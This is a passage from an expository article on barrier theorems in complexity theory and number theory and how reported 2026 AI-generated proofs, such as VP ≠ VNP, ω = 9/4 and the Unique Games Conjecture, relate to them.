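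Zhang asks whether undecidable problems could provide a firmer basis, since no future algorithm can solve them in general. But a user's secret has to be finite and the system has to be practical to use, and undecidability does not make any finite set of instances hard. Zhang's example encryption scheme hides the secret in a system of quadratic equations, and it is secure only if no fast algorithm can solve them, which is unproved.

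## Barrier theorems around P versus NP

No method tried since 1971 has settled P versus NP, and complexity theorists can partly explain why. In 1975, 1994 and 2008 they proved three barrier theorems, each about a different family of methods. If an unproved assumption behind one of the theorems holds, a proof of P ≠ NP must use something outside all three families. None of the theorems shows that P versus NP is independent of ZFC or that a proof would be long.

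### Relativization

The proof of the halting theorem is a *diagonal argument*, which constructs a program that does the opposite of any prediction about it. With a time limit added, the same idea shows that programs can solve some problems in n³ steps but not in n². One might naturally hope that a cleverer diagonal argument would show that some NP problem cannot be solved by any polynomial-time program.

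Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that no diagonal argument is enough on its own to settle P versus NP. They used *oracles*, imaginary devices that answer any question of one fixed kind in a single step. An oracle is a set A of texts, and a program can check whether a text it has written down belongs to A. P^A and NP^A are the versions of P and NP in which every program can use A. Diagonal arguments still work with an oracle, because whenever the simulated program checks a text against A, the simulating program can make the same check. A proof *relativizes* if it stays valid whichever oracle we give to all the programs in it.

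Baker, Gill and Solovay found an oracle A for which P^A = NP^A and an oracle B for which P^B ≠ NP^B. A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also prove that P^A ≠ NP^A, which is false. A relativizing proof of P = NP would fail in the same way for B.

P and NP become equal when programs can consult the oracle A, which solves one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that programs can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. A program without access to A can solve any problem in NP^A within this memory limit by trying every possible solution in turn, reusing the same memory, and working out A's answers itself. Every problem in NP^A is therefore in PSPACE, so a program with access to A can quickly translate it into a question for A and solve it.

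We build the oracle B so that its members are hard to find. The problem is to decide whether B contains any string of 0s and 1s of length n. If it does, a program that can query B can confirm this when given one such string, so the problem is in NP^B. To keep it out of P^B, we go through the polynomial-time programs one at a time. Suppose a program takes n³ steps, and let n be 100. The program can query at most a million of the roughly 10³⁰ strings of this length, and we answer "no" every time. If it answers that B has a member of length 100, we put none in B. If it answers that B has none, we put in a string it did not query. The program is wrong either way, and we move on to the next one with a larger n.

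### How IP = PSPACE got past relativization

A proof that does not relativize must use some fact about computation that fails when programs have an oracle. Complexity theorists found a powerful example in 1990 while studying interactive proofs, in which a verifier with polynomial time and random numbers questions a prover who has unlimited computing power but may lie. IP is the class of problems for which the prover can convince the verifier of every correct "yes" answer and almost never of an incorrect one. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had found an oracle with which some coNP problems have no interactive proof. Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan nevertheless found interactive proofs for all of coNP, and Adi Shamir extended their method to show that IP = PSPACE.

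The method, *arithmetization*, replaces a logical formula with a polynomial. The formula "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has a value when x is a number other than 0 or 1, such as 5. If the prover claims that three assignments satisfy the formula, this means that the polynomial's values at the four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 3.

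1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x that results from setting y to 0, then to 1, and adding. An honest prover sends x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5. The value of x + 1 there is 6, so the prover must now show that 5 − 4y, the original polynomial with x = 5, adds up to 6 over y = 0 and y = 1.
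4. When no variables are left, the verifier calculates the original polynomial at the chosen point and compares.

A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, but this procedure takes only 100 rounds. A prover who claimed four satisfying assignments would have to send a different polynomial in the first step, such as 2x + 1. This agrees with the correct polynomial, x + 1, only at x = 0, so a random choice from a large range almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The proof does not relativize because arithmetization needs a formula to convert, and an arbitrary oracle doesn't have one.

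### Natural proofs

In the 1980s many researchers turned from programs to circuits. For each input length, we can convert a polynomial-time program into a circuit of polynomial size, so a proof that SAT needs larger circuits would show that P ≠ NP. They made quick progress on restricted kinds of circuit, but not on circuits in general. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, puts the best lower bounds on general circuits for explicit functions at just over three gates per input.

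Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich offered an explanation in 1994. They noticed that the successful proofs had a common form. One example concerns circuits with a fixed number of layers of "and", "or" and "not". If such a circuit has polynomial size, we can make its output constant by fixing suitable values for most of its inputs. The parity function, which tells us whether the number of 1s is odd, never becomes constant while any input is free, so it needs larger circuits of this kind. The proof uses a property, staying non-constant when we fix most of the inputs, that parity has and every function with small circuits of this kind lacks. The property also has two further features:

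- It is *constructive*. Given a table of the function's values for all 2ⁿ inputs, a program can test for the property in time polynomial in the length of the table. Each input is fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or free, so there are only 3ⁿ cases to try, which is about (2ⁿ)^1.58.
- It is *large*. A substantial share of all functions have it. In this example nearly all of them do.

Razborov and Rudich called such proofs *natural* and showed that they cannot establish strong lower bounds for general circuits if good *pseudorandom functions* exist. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to calculate values quickly, and nobody without the key can efficiently tell it from a function whose values are chosen at random. The argument runs as follows:

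1. Suppose that some constructive and large property belongs to no function with polynomial-size circuits.
2. For any given key, a pseudorandom function is quick to calculate. It therefore has small circuits and lacks the property.
3. A random function has the property reasonably often, because the property is large.
4. The program that tests for the property can therefore distinguish the two. It takes about 2^(cn) steps for some constant c, because the table has 2ⁿ entries.
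5. With a long enough key, still of polynomial length, a good pseudorandom function should withstand attacks that take 2^(n²) steps. The test would break it.

A natural proof that some problems are hard would give an algorithm for breaking codes. This barrier assumes that pseudorandom functions of this strength exist. They do if, for example, factoring n-digit numbers takes at least 2^(n^ε) steps for some fixed ε above zero. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict the assumption, because the new algorithms take more steps than that. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December do not obviously contradict it either, since they affect only some algorithms and the barrier needs just one secure pseudorandom function.

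A diagonal argument can avoid the natural proofs barrier because it can construct one function that disagrees with every small circuit, without finding a property that random functions share. But diagonal arguments on their own relativize, so using them to prove P ≠ NP also requires a technique that does not relativize.

### Algebrization

In 1998 Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf combined arithmetization with diagonalization to show that some very hard problems need circuits of more than polynomial size. "Yes" answers to these problems have exponentially long proofs that a randomised program can check in exponential time. The proof avoids both the relativization and natural proofs barriers, so the same approach might also work for NP.

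Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that arithmetization cannot settle P versus NP. To put the oracle A in a form that arithmetization can use, they paired it with a low-degree polynomial Ã that matches A's answers when all its inputs are 0 or 1, and that programs can also evaluate at other numbers. For example, if A contains the strings 01, 10 and 11 but not 00, then Ã can be x + y − xy. A proof that one class contains problems outside another *algebrizes* if it still works when programs for the first class can use Ã and those for the second have only A. A proof that one class lies inside another algebrizes if it still works when programs for the first class have only A and those for the second can use Ã. The proof of IP = PSPACE algebrizes, and so do the other main results based on arithmetization.

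Aaronson and Wigderson then built oracles for both possible answers again. For one A, NP with access to Ã is no more powerful than P with access to A, so a proof of P ≠ NP has to use more about how computers work than arithmetization does. For another, NP^A contains a problem that no polynomial-time program can solve, even with access to Ã. Such a program can query Ã at a million points and still miss a hidden string, because some low-degree polynomial is zero at all those points and 1 at the string.

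### A lower bound from a faster algorithm

Ryan Williams got past all three barriers in 2010 by proving that ACC circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the version of NP in which solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. ACC circuits have polynomial size and a fixed number of layers. Besides "and", "or" and "not" gates, they may use gates that test whether the number of true inputs is a multiple of some fixed number, such as 6. Before his proof, nobody could rule out that three layers of such counting gates were enough for all of NEXP.

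1. Williams found an algorithm that determines whether any input makes an ACC circuit's output true. It takes noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ steps, so it is better than trying every input.
2. Suppose that every NEXP problem had ACC circuits. Then whenever an instance of such a problem has a solution, it has one that a small ACC circuit describes. Given a number i, the circuit outputs the i-th digit of the solution.
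3. To solve a problem that normally takes 2ⁿ steps with guessing, we could guess this small circuit instead of the whole solution, and use the algorithm to check it in fewer steps.
4. A diagonal argument shows that some of these problems cannot be solved in so few steps, even with guessing. So the circuits do not exist.

The algorithm relies on the internal structure of ACC circuits, which adding an oracle would destroy, and the proof is not natural because it uses a diagonal argument. In 2018 Cody Murray and Williams replaced NEXP in the result with a much smaller class that is still larger than NP.

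Williams's approach uses faster algorithms to prove that other problems are hard. Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola proved that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, some problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle needs circuits of more than linear size. This is much weaker than a superpolynomial bound for SAT.

### The permanent and the determinant

Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of P versus NP in 1979, using two polynomials that look almost the same. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. To compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, we choose n entries, one from each row and column, multiply them, and add the products for all such choices. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products have a minus sign. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7,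 8, 9) has determinant 0 and permanent 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but we can find its determinant in a few thousand operations. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another does not change the determinant, so we can simplify the matrix until only one product is left. This method fails for the permanent, because the same subtraction can change it. If all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1, the permanent is 2, and subtracting the first row from the second reduces it to 0. Valiant showed that calculating the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

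An *arithmetic circuit* builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results. VP consists of the families of polynomials that have polynomial degree and circuits of polynomial size. VNP consists of the families we get from VP by setting some of the variables to 0 or 1 in every possible way and adding up the results, which can mean exponentially many terms. As *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) recounts, Valiant proved that the permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits. The exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same. The permanent then equals the determinant, which is in VP, so mathematicians have to use another polynomial.

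Until late 2026, the known lower bounds for the permanent were tiny. An n × n matrix has n² entries, so any circuit for the permanent needs about n² operations to use them all. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson was excited in August by an OpenAI bound of order n² log log n, from *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. For formulas, which are circuits that cannot reuse intermediate results, *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* proves a bound of order n⁴/log n by counting how many coefficients of the permanent can vary independently.

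### The proofs of November 2026

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own 3 hours and 47 minutes later. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, while researchers helped improve the presentation. Anthropic's paper covers every kind of arithmetic, including the exceptional one. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's Lean proof has 440,000 lines.

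Anthropic's model proved that circuits for the permanent need size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The Ω leaves a constant factor in the exponent unspecified. If that factor is 1 and logarithms are base 2, Anthropic's bound is n^((log n)^(1/3)). The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but the exponent grows very slowly. Anthropic's bound reaches n¹⁰ only when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and OpenAI's only when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ, so the permanent could need circuits far larger than either bound.

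Aaronson describes both proofs as an elaborate "compression" followed by a diagonal argument. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof splits into two cases using a variant of Volker Strassen's *asymptotic spectrum*, a theory of how the amount of computation grows when we combine many copies of a calculation. One case uses the rank of a matrix (the maximum number of linearly independent rows), and the other uses a diagonal argument. In outline, the proof resembles Williams's, which also shortens a computation and then uses a diagonal argument to show that it cannot be that short.

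Aaronson thinks the diagonal step also lets the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier. He suspects there is an explanation for how they avoid an algebraic form of relativization too, but wrote that he did not yet know it.

### An algebraic version of natural proofs

It is less clear whether VP versus VNP has its own natural proofs barrier. Michael Forbes, Amir Shpilka and Ben Lee Volk proposed one in 2017, as did Joshua Grochow, Mrinal Kumar, Michael Saks and Shubhangi Saraf. Suppose, as a simple example, that the only "easy" polynomials are the squares of linear ones, such as x² + 2x + 1. For a quadratic ax² + bx + c, the expression b² − 4ac is zero for every square, but it is −4 for x² + 1, so x² + 1 is not a square. An *algebraically natural* proof works the same way for circuits. It uses a polynomial in the coefficients that is zero for every polynomial with small circuits and non-zero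 for the permanent. This polynomial must also have fairly small circuits itself.

If no such test polynomial exists, these methods cannot prove that VP ≠ VNP. But the barrier is only a conjecture, because specialists do not trust any algebraic counterpart of pseudorandom functions as much as they trust the Boolean kind. Proofs that use rank are usually algebraically natural, because a matrix has low rank exactly when certain determinants are zero, and determinants have small circuits. The diagonal case in Anthropic's proof presumably handles what the rank argument cannot.

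In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni launched *geometric complexity theory*, a different plan for getting around the natural proofs barrier. Its first goal was to show that we cannot write the permanent of an n × n matrix as the determinant of a matrix only polynomially larger. The 2 × 2 permanent ad + bc is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). For the 3 × 3 permanent we need a 7 × 7 matrix, and the best general construction for the n × n permanent uses a matrix with 2ⁿ − 1 rows.

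Geometric complexity theory relies on symmetry. The permanent and the determinant are each determined by their symmetries, a property almost no other polynomials have, so arguments based on it need not be large in Razborov and Rudich's sense. If small determinants could express the permanent, certain algebraic structures built from the permanent's symmetries would also have to occur for the determinant. Finding a structure that occurs for the permanent but not for the determinant would therefore prove the lower bound. In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova showed that this simplest version of the programme cannot give a superpolynomial bound. Their result left open harder versions that count how often each structure occurs. Mulmuley expected the programme to take about a century.

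The 2026 proofs reached the programme's first goal by other means, since Anthropic's lower bound for circuits also applies to the size of the determinant. Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It is unclear what this means for the rest of the programme.

### How far VP ≠ VNP goes towards P ≠ NP

Bürgisser showed in 2000 that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, VP = VNP over the complex numbers would give every NP problem polynomial-size circuits. Since that hypothesis has now been proved, any proof of P ≠ NP that works by showing SAT needs superpolynomial-size circuits would also prove VP ≠ VNP over the complex numbers.

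VP ≠ VNP does not imply that SAT needs large circuits. In his post on the proofs, Fortnow explains that the closest Boolean statement to VP ≠ VNP is the weaker claim that circuits of polynomial size and depth around (log n)² cannot count the solutions of NP problems. VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this. Boolean circuits can work on the individual digits of a number, which arithmetic circuits cannot, so there could be a fast Boolean way to calculate the permanent.

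Fortnow gives an example of the difference. Determining whether some input makes a Boolean circuit output true is NP-complete, even if the circuit has only two layers. For a circuit in VP, the corresponding question is whether the polynomial is ever non-zero. A program can answer that by evaluating the polynomial at random points, because a non-zero polynomial of low degree is zero at only a small share of them. The Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) quotes two British researchers who take a similar view. Tom Gur said the proofs go far beyond earlier techniques but their range of application needs more study, and Varun Kanade said P versus NP still needs new methods.

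### A public search by AI agents

Since 22 November, the website pequalnp.com has shown a large group of AI agents working on P versus NP. According to Maier, six programmes cover different approaches, including geometric complexity theory, Williams's method and a search for a fast algorithm that would show P = NP. Some agents argue informally, and others translate the arguments that survive into Lean. A "red team" looks for counterexamples, and a "barrier desk" tests each new approach against relativization, natural proofs and algebrization.

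About twenty hours after the start, 117 agents had produced 457 checked lemmas and refuted five claims. The results were small. For example, one lemma showed that, in a smallest possible circuit, a certain kind of internal wire feeds at most two gates. None of the six programmes had reached a checked milestone. The barrier desk's verdicts are less reliable than the lemmas because an agent produces them and Lean does not check them.

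By 29 November the question was still open. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) notes that the number of checked lemmas does not measure progress, since one lemma that removes an assumption from every earlier proof could matter more than hundreds of others. The barrier desk is nevertheless a sensible use of barrier theorems, because a system that generates thousands of ideas a day saves a lot of computing by rejecting those that would also work with every oracle.

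### Two forecasts

Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in June 2026 that he did not expect people, machines or both together to settle P versus NP in his lifetime. His main reason was that polynomial-time programs can work in ways that have no visible connection to the problem. He borrowed an example from his co-blogger, William Gasarch. To find out whether a network contains k points that are all connected to one another, a program might calculate the eigenvalues of the network's table of connections and answer "yes" if two of them in prime-numbered positions differ by more than 1/k. This test does not work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every program of this sort. The only general way we know to reason about such programs is to simulate them, and relativization shows that simulation is not enough.

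Turing's short proof also ruled out infinitely many programs, as one reader objected, but it is a diagonal argument that relativizes, so it does not address Fortnow's point about simulation.

Later events weakened some of Fortnow's other reasons. He had mentioned a huge gap between Erdős's problems, which AI had begun to solve, and the Millennium Prize problems, and said he could not get an AI system to give him a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. Within six months AI had helped to settle two Millennium problems, and both companies had formalised their proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow did not change his forecast. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on 3 December, he compared using language models on P versus NP to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

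On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". He had just seen two more results from OpenAI. The first was a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. He had never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The second was a nearly exact count of the linear operations needed for the Fourier transform of N numbers, N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as N grows. AI had settled both questions, since each lower bound matched the best algorithm.

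All of these lower bounds are for algebraic computation. Gasarch noted on Computational Complexity that there is no such bound for matrix multiplication with Boolean circuits, and that experts expect one to take a long time. So Aaronson's evidence does not show that AI has found a way to handle Boolean computation, which Fortnow says is missing. But the lack of gradual progress is also weak evidence for Fortnow's forecast. Three months before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the best circuit bound for the permanent was barely above the number of entries in the matrix. The best Boolean bounds are similarly weak today, at only a few gates per input.

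In June Fortnow named two problems that should be vastly easier than proving P ≠ NP. One is to determine whether every problem with a fast randomised algorithm also has a subexponential deterministic one. The other is to prove that no algorithm solves SAT in quadratic time. If AI settled either, that would be better evidence for Aaronson's forecast than another algebraic lower bound.

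## Barriers to particular methods in number theory and algorithms

Researchers have also proved barrier theorems about methods that have little to do with P versus NP. Three well-known examples concern multiplying matrices quickly, finding pairs of primes, and proving that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. AI systems produced major results in all three areas in autumn 2026, so we can compare those results with what each barrier excluded.

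### Multiplying matrices

The ordinary method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. To multiply larger matrices, we can cut each into quarters, treat the quarters as the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, and use the same method on every product of quarters. For n = 1,024 this takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, compared with about 1.07 billion by the ordinary method. In general the number of multiplications grows like n^2.81.

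The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, ω, is the smallest number such that, for every ε > 0, two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^(ω+ε) operations. It is at least 2 because the product has n² entries. Aaronson recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that ω = 2, though he knew of no strong argument for it.

Most of the progress since the 1980s came from Strassen's *laser method*, which works roughly as follows:

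1. Choose some other algebraic calculation that becomes cheap, per copy, when we do many copies together.
2. The combined calculation breaks up into blocks, each of which is a small matrix product, but the blocks share variables.
3. Set some of the variables to zero, so that the remaining blocks have no variables in common.
4. We now have many separate matrix products for the price of the original calculation, and this gives an upper bound on ω.

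Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found a starting calculation that gave an upper bound of 2.376 on the exponent of matrix multiplication in 1990. By 2024, other researchers had used the same calculation to lower the bound to 2.3713.

In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the usual analysis of this calculation could never bring the exponent down to 2.3725, however many copies were taken. They also showed that a wide class of variants could never reach 2.3078. In 2022 Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou got below the first limit, reaching 2.3719 from the same calculation by treating its three sets of variables differently, which the usual analysis does not do. In 2018 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved that a much more general method cannot reach 2 from this calculation or from many similar ones. Later work put the limit for Coppersmith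 and Winograd's calculation at about 2.168.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reported that in October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. Since this is below 2.3078, OpenAI's method must lie outside the class that Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall studied. The new bound is still above the limit of 2.168. Three weeks later Shpilka (2026) gave his own account of the result in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

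There is also a barrier to proving that ω is greater than 2. The standard way to prove such lower bounds is to convert a calculation into an ordinary matrix, so that any calculation with few multiplications gives a matrix of low rank. In 2018 Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson proved that these rank methods cannot show that multiplying n × n matrices takes more than about 8n² multiplications, so the methods cannot show that ω is greater than 2.

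On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4 in every number system. The proof must use something stronger than a rank method. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page paper with a partial machine-checked proof. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), one step is a lower bound on the size of Boolean circuits that determine whether n items are all different. The bound is n times a power of log n, and is the first for a problem of this kind to grow faster than linearly. Two outside mathematicians pointed this out after OpenAI published the paper. The bound is far smaller than a proof of P ≠ NP would need, but it shows that AI's progress on lower bounds extends beyond algebraic computation.

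Since ω is 9/4, no starting calculation could have let the laser method reach ω = 2. The 2018 limits on the method had seemed to explain why nobody had reached 2, and to suggest looking for a better starting calculation.

### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

A sieve estimates how many numbers in a list have no small prime factors. It does this by counting the multiples of 2, of 3, of 6 and so on. The table shows two lists of four numbers, sorted by whether they are multiples of 2 and 3.

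| | Neither | 2 only | 3 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 11 | 8 | 27 | 12 |
| List B | 25 | 10 | 21 | 24 |

Each list has two multiples of 2, two multiples of 3 and one multiple of 6. The sieve therefore correctly calculates that 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 number in each list is divisible by neither 2 nor 3. In list A this number is the prime 11, but in list B it is 25, which is 5 × 5. Every number in list A has an odd number of prime factors, counting repetitions, and every number in list B has an even number.

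We could separate these two lists by counting multiples of 5 as well. Atle Selberg showed in the 1940s that such extra counts do not help for long lists. Of the numbers up to a million, 499,735 have an even number of prime factors and 500,265 have an odd number. The multiples of any number d also divide almost equally between the two groups, unless d is close to the upper limit. A sieve that uses only these counts must give nearly the same answer for both groups. The group with an even number of prime factors contains no primes, so the sieve cannot prove that the other contains any. Number theorists call this the *parity problem*.

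The parity problem affects twin primes because n(n + 2) has exactly two prime factors, an even number, when n and n + 2 are both prime. The counts available to a sieve are consistent with n(n + 2) always having an odd number of prime factors. Chen Jingrun proved in 1973 that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 has at most two prime factors, but a sieve alone cannot show that p + 2 is prime for infinitely many of them.

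Recent work on gaps between primes uses sieves to prove a more modest result, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. In *Bounded gaps between primes*, Stadlmann (2026) moves a fixed pattern of 49 numbers, spanning 240, along the number line and shows that, with suitable weights, the pattern contains more than one prime on average. Some positions must therefore contain at least two primes. The previous record of 246 came from a pattern of 50 numbers. Because of the parity problem, this approach cannot prove a bound below 6, even assuming a strong conjecture about how evenly primes are distributed among remainders. GPT-6's record of 186 is far above 6, so the barrier has not yet mattered.

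In 1998, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec got past the parity problem in one case by proving that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴, such as 97 = 9² + 2⁴. Besides using the usual counts, they showed that terms with even and odd numbers of prime factors nearly balance in certain sums over products of two large numbers. This was possible because a² + b⁴ factorises as (a + b²i)(a − b²i) in the complex numbers. Nobody has found a comparable argument for pairs of primes n and n + 2.

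GPT-6 Astra's weak version of Goldbach's conjecture ensures that both numbers in the sum have an odd number of prime factors, but it does not limit how many. A sieve can limit the number of prime factors but cannot ensure that it is odd. Goldbach's conjecture requires the number of factors to be both limited and odd.

### Landau–Siegel zeros

A sieve could get around the parity problem in one hypothetical situation. For an odd prime p other than 163, let χ(p) be 1 if −163 leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p, and −1 otherwise. A separate rule gives χ(2) = −1, and χ(163) is 0. For other numbers, we multiply the values at their prime factors, so χ(15) = χ(3)χ(5). Every prime below 41 has χ(p) = −1, so for every n up to 40, χ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and −1 if odd. But χ(n) depends only on the remainder when n is divided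 by 163, and sieves can use remainders.

This match ends at 41, because χ(41) = 1. A *Landau–Siegel zero* would be a real number s, extremely close to 1, at which the sum χ(1)/1ˢ + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + … equals zero, where χ is a function built in the same way from another number d. If one existed, the match for that χ would continue, with few exceptions, far beyond the size of d. 163 is the largest of nine numbers with a special property that Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed, and Tao (2026) explains in *An experimental AI-math challenge* that a large enough tenth would produce such a zero. Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth, but his proof did not rule out such zeros for other values of d. In 1983 Roger Heath-Brown proved that if there are infinitely many Landau–Siegel zeros, there are infinitely many twin primes.

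Most number theorists expected that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, but the parity problem made this hard to prove. Such a zero would require χ(p) = −1 for nearly every prime p. The standard sieve bound cannot rule this out, because it is about twice the true number of primes with a given remainder, and half of the possible remainders have χ = −1.

OpenAI's proof that there are none, dated 1 October 2026, recovers this factor of two. In the version given by Granville (2026), in *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"*, we add up (log p)/p over primes up to x. For all primes together, the total is about log x. Granville shows that the primes with χ(p) = −1 contribute at most about half of this when x is much larger than d. The argument runs roughly as follows:

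1. If χ(p) = −1, raising u + v√d to the power p gives u − v√d plus a multiple of p. For d = 2 and p = 3, for example, (1 + √2)³ = 7 + 5√2, which is 1 − √2 plus 3(2 + 2√2).
2. We build a large matrix from powers of many numbers u + v√d and their partners u − v√d. Step 1 lets us combine its rows so that many of them become multiples of p, or of higher powers of p. A large power of p therefore divides the determinant.
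3. The determinant is not zero. The proof of this counts repeated zeros of a polynomial, as in Stepanov's method.
4. The entries are not very large, which limits the size of the determinant. Since it is not zero, high powers of too many primes cannot all divide it.

The first step gives information about p that is not a count of multiples, so the parity problem does not apply to this argument.

Mathematicians soon found shorter versions. The original proof is nine pages long, according to Kerr (2026) in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*. Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist*, calls it terse and fills in the details. Kerr, with help from ChatGPT, then replaced the determinant with a counting argument. If there are more polynomials of a certain kind than possible lists of remainders, two of them give the same list, and their difference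 is zero at all the relevant points. A 1981 theorem by David Masser shows that the difference has too low a degree to be zero at all of them. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that Kerr's version is six pages long and a later one by Ben Green is five. It also reports that Abhishek Saha, a professor in London, asked how mathematicians had missed a five-page proof for decades.

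Granville uses the result to give an elementary proof that, for large Q, every remainder that shares no factor with Q is left when some prime no greater than Q^138 is divided by Q. But the result does not help with the parity problem for twin primes. It rules out Heath-Brown's approach, since the zeros he needed do not exist.

The twin prime conjecture was still open in early December 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not enough to settle it. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (2026) derives a formula for the number of prime pairs from that hypothesis and a further conjecture about average values of the zeta function. *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets* (Li and Liu, 2026) assumes a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and shows that at most about √N of the even numbers up to N can be exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture. It also cites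 a theorem that excludes all large exceptions if two unproved estimates hold. One of these estimates concerns the Möbius function, which, for numbers without repeated prime factors, is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. This estimate would supply the information about parity that a sieve lacks.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose we have a list of equations such as x − y = 3, where each variable is a whole number from 0 to 9 and 0 follows 9, as on a dial. The value of one variable in an equation determines the other, so complexity theorists call this a *unique game*. If all the equations can hold at once, we can find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the equations from there. If only 99% of them can hold, this method fails, because one bad equation makes every value we work out from it wrong.

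In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that for every ε > 0, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists in which at least a share 1 − ε of the equations can hold at once from lists in which at most a share ε can. The conjecture has consequences for many other problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and Khot's conjecture implies that improving on this guarantee is NP-hard.

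One plan for proving the conjecture was to start from a mild form of hardness and amplify it by *parallel repetition*, which bundles several equations and counts the bundle only if all of them hold. Ran Raz found in 2008 that this can work much more slowly than people had hoped. His example is a ring of m points, where m is odd, so we cannot colour the points with two colours and have neighbours always differ. The plan required about m repetitions to be enough to make this small failure large, but the ring needs about m².

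Another obstacle is an algorithm that Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer published in 2010. It solves unique games of size n in about 2^(n^δ) steps, where δ shrinks towards zero along with ε. If someone proved the conjecture by translating 3-SAT into unique games of nearly the same size, this algorithm would also solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^δ) steps, which would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Any such translation therefore probably has to produce much larger games as ε gets smaller. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a weaker version of the conjecture, in which half of the equations can hold instead of nearly all.

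OpenAI released a proof of the full conjecture on 6 October 2026. The two obstacles had excluded the simplest form of parallel repetition and, probably, translations that keep the problem small, but they had not made a proof impossible. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. According to 新智元, she also said it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. The same report states that Minzer's group had rushed to publish proofs of related statements after hearing rumours of OpenAI's work.

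### What a barrier predicts

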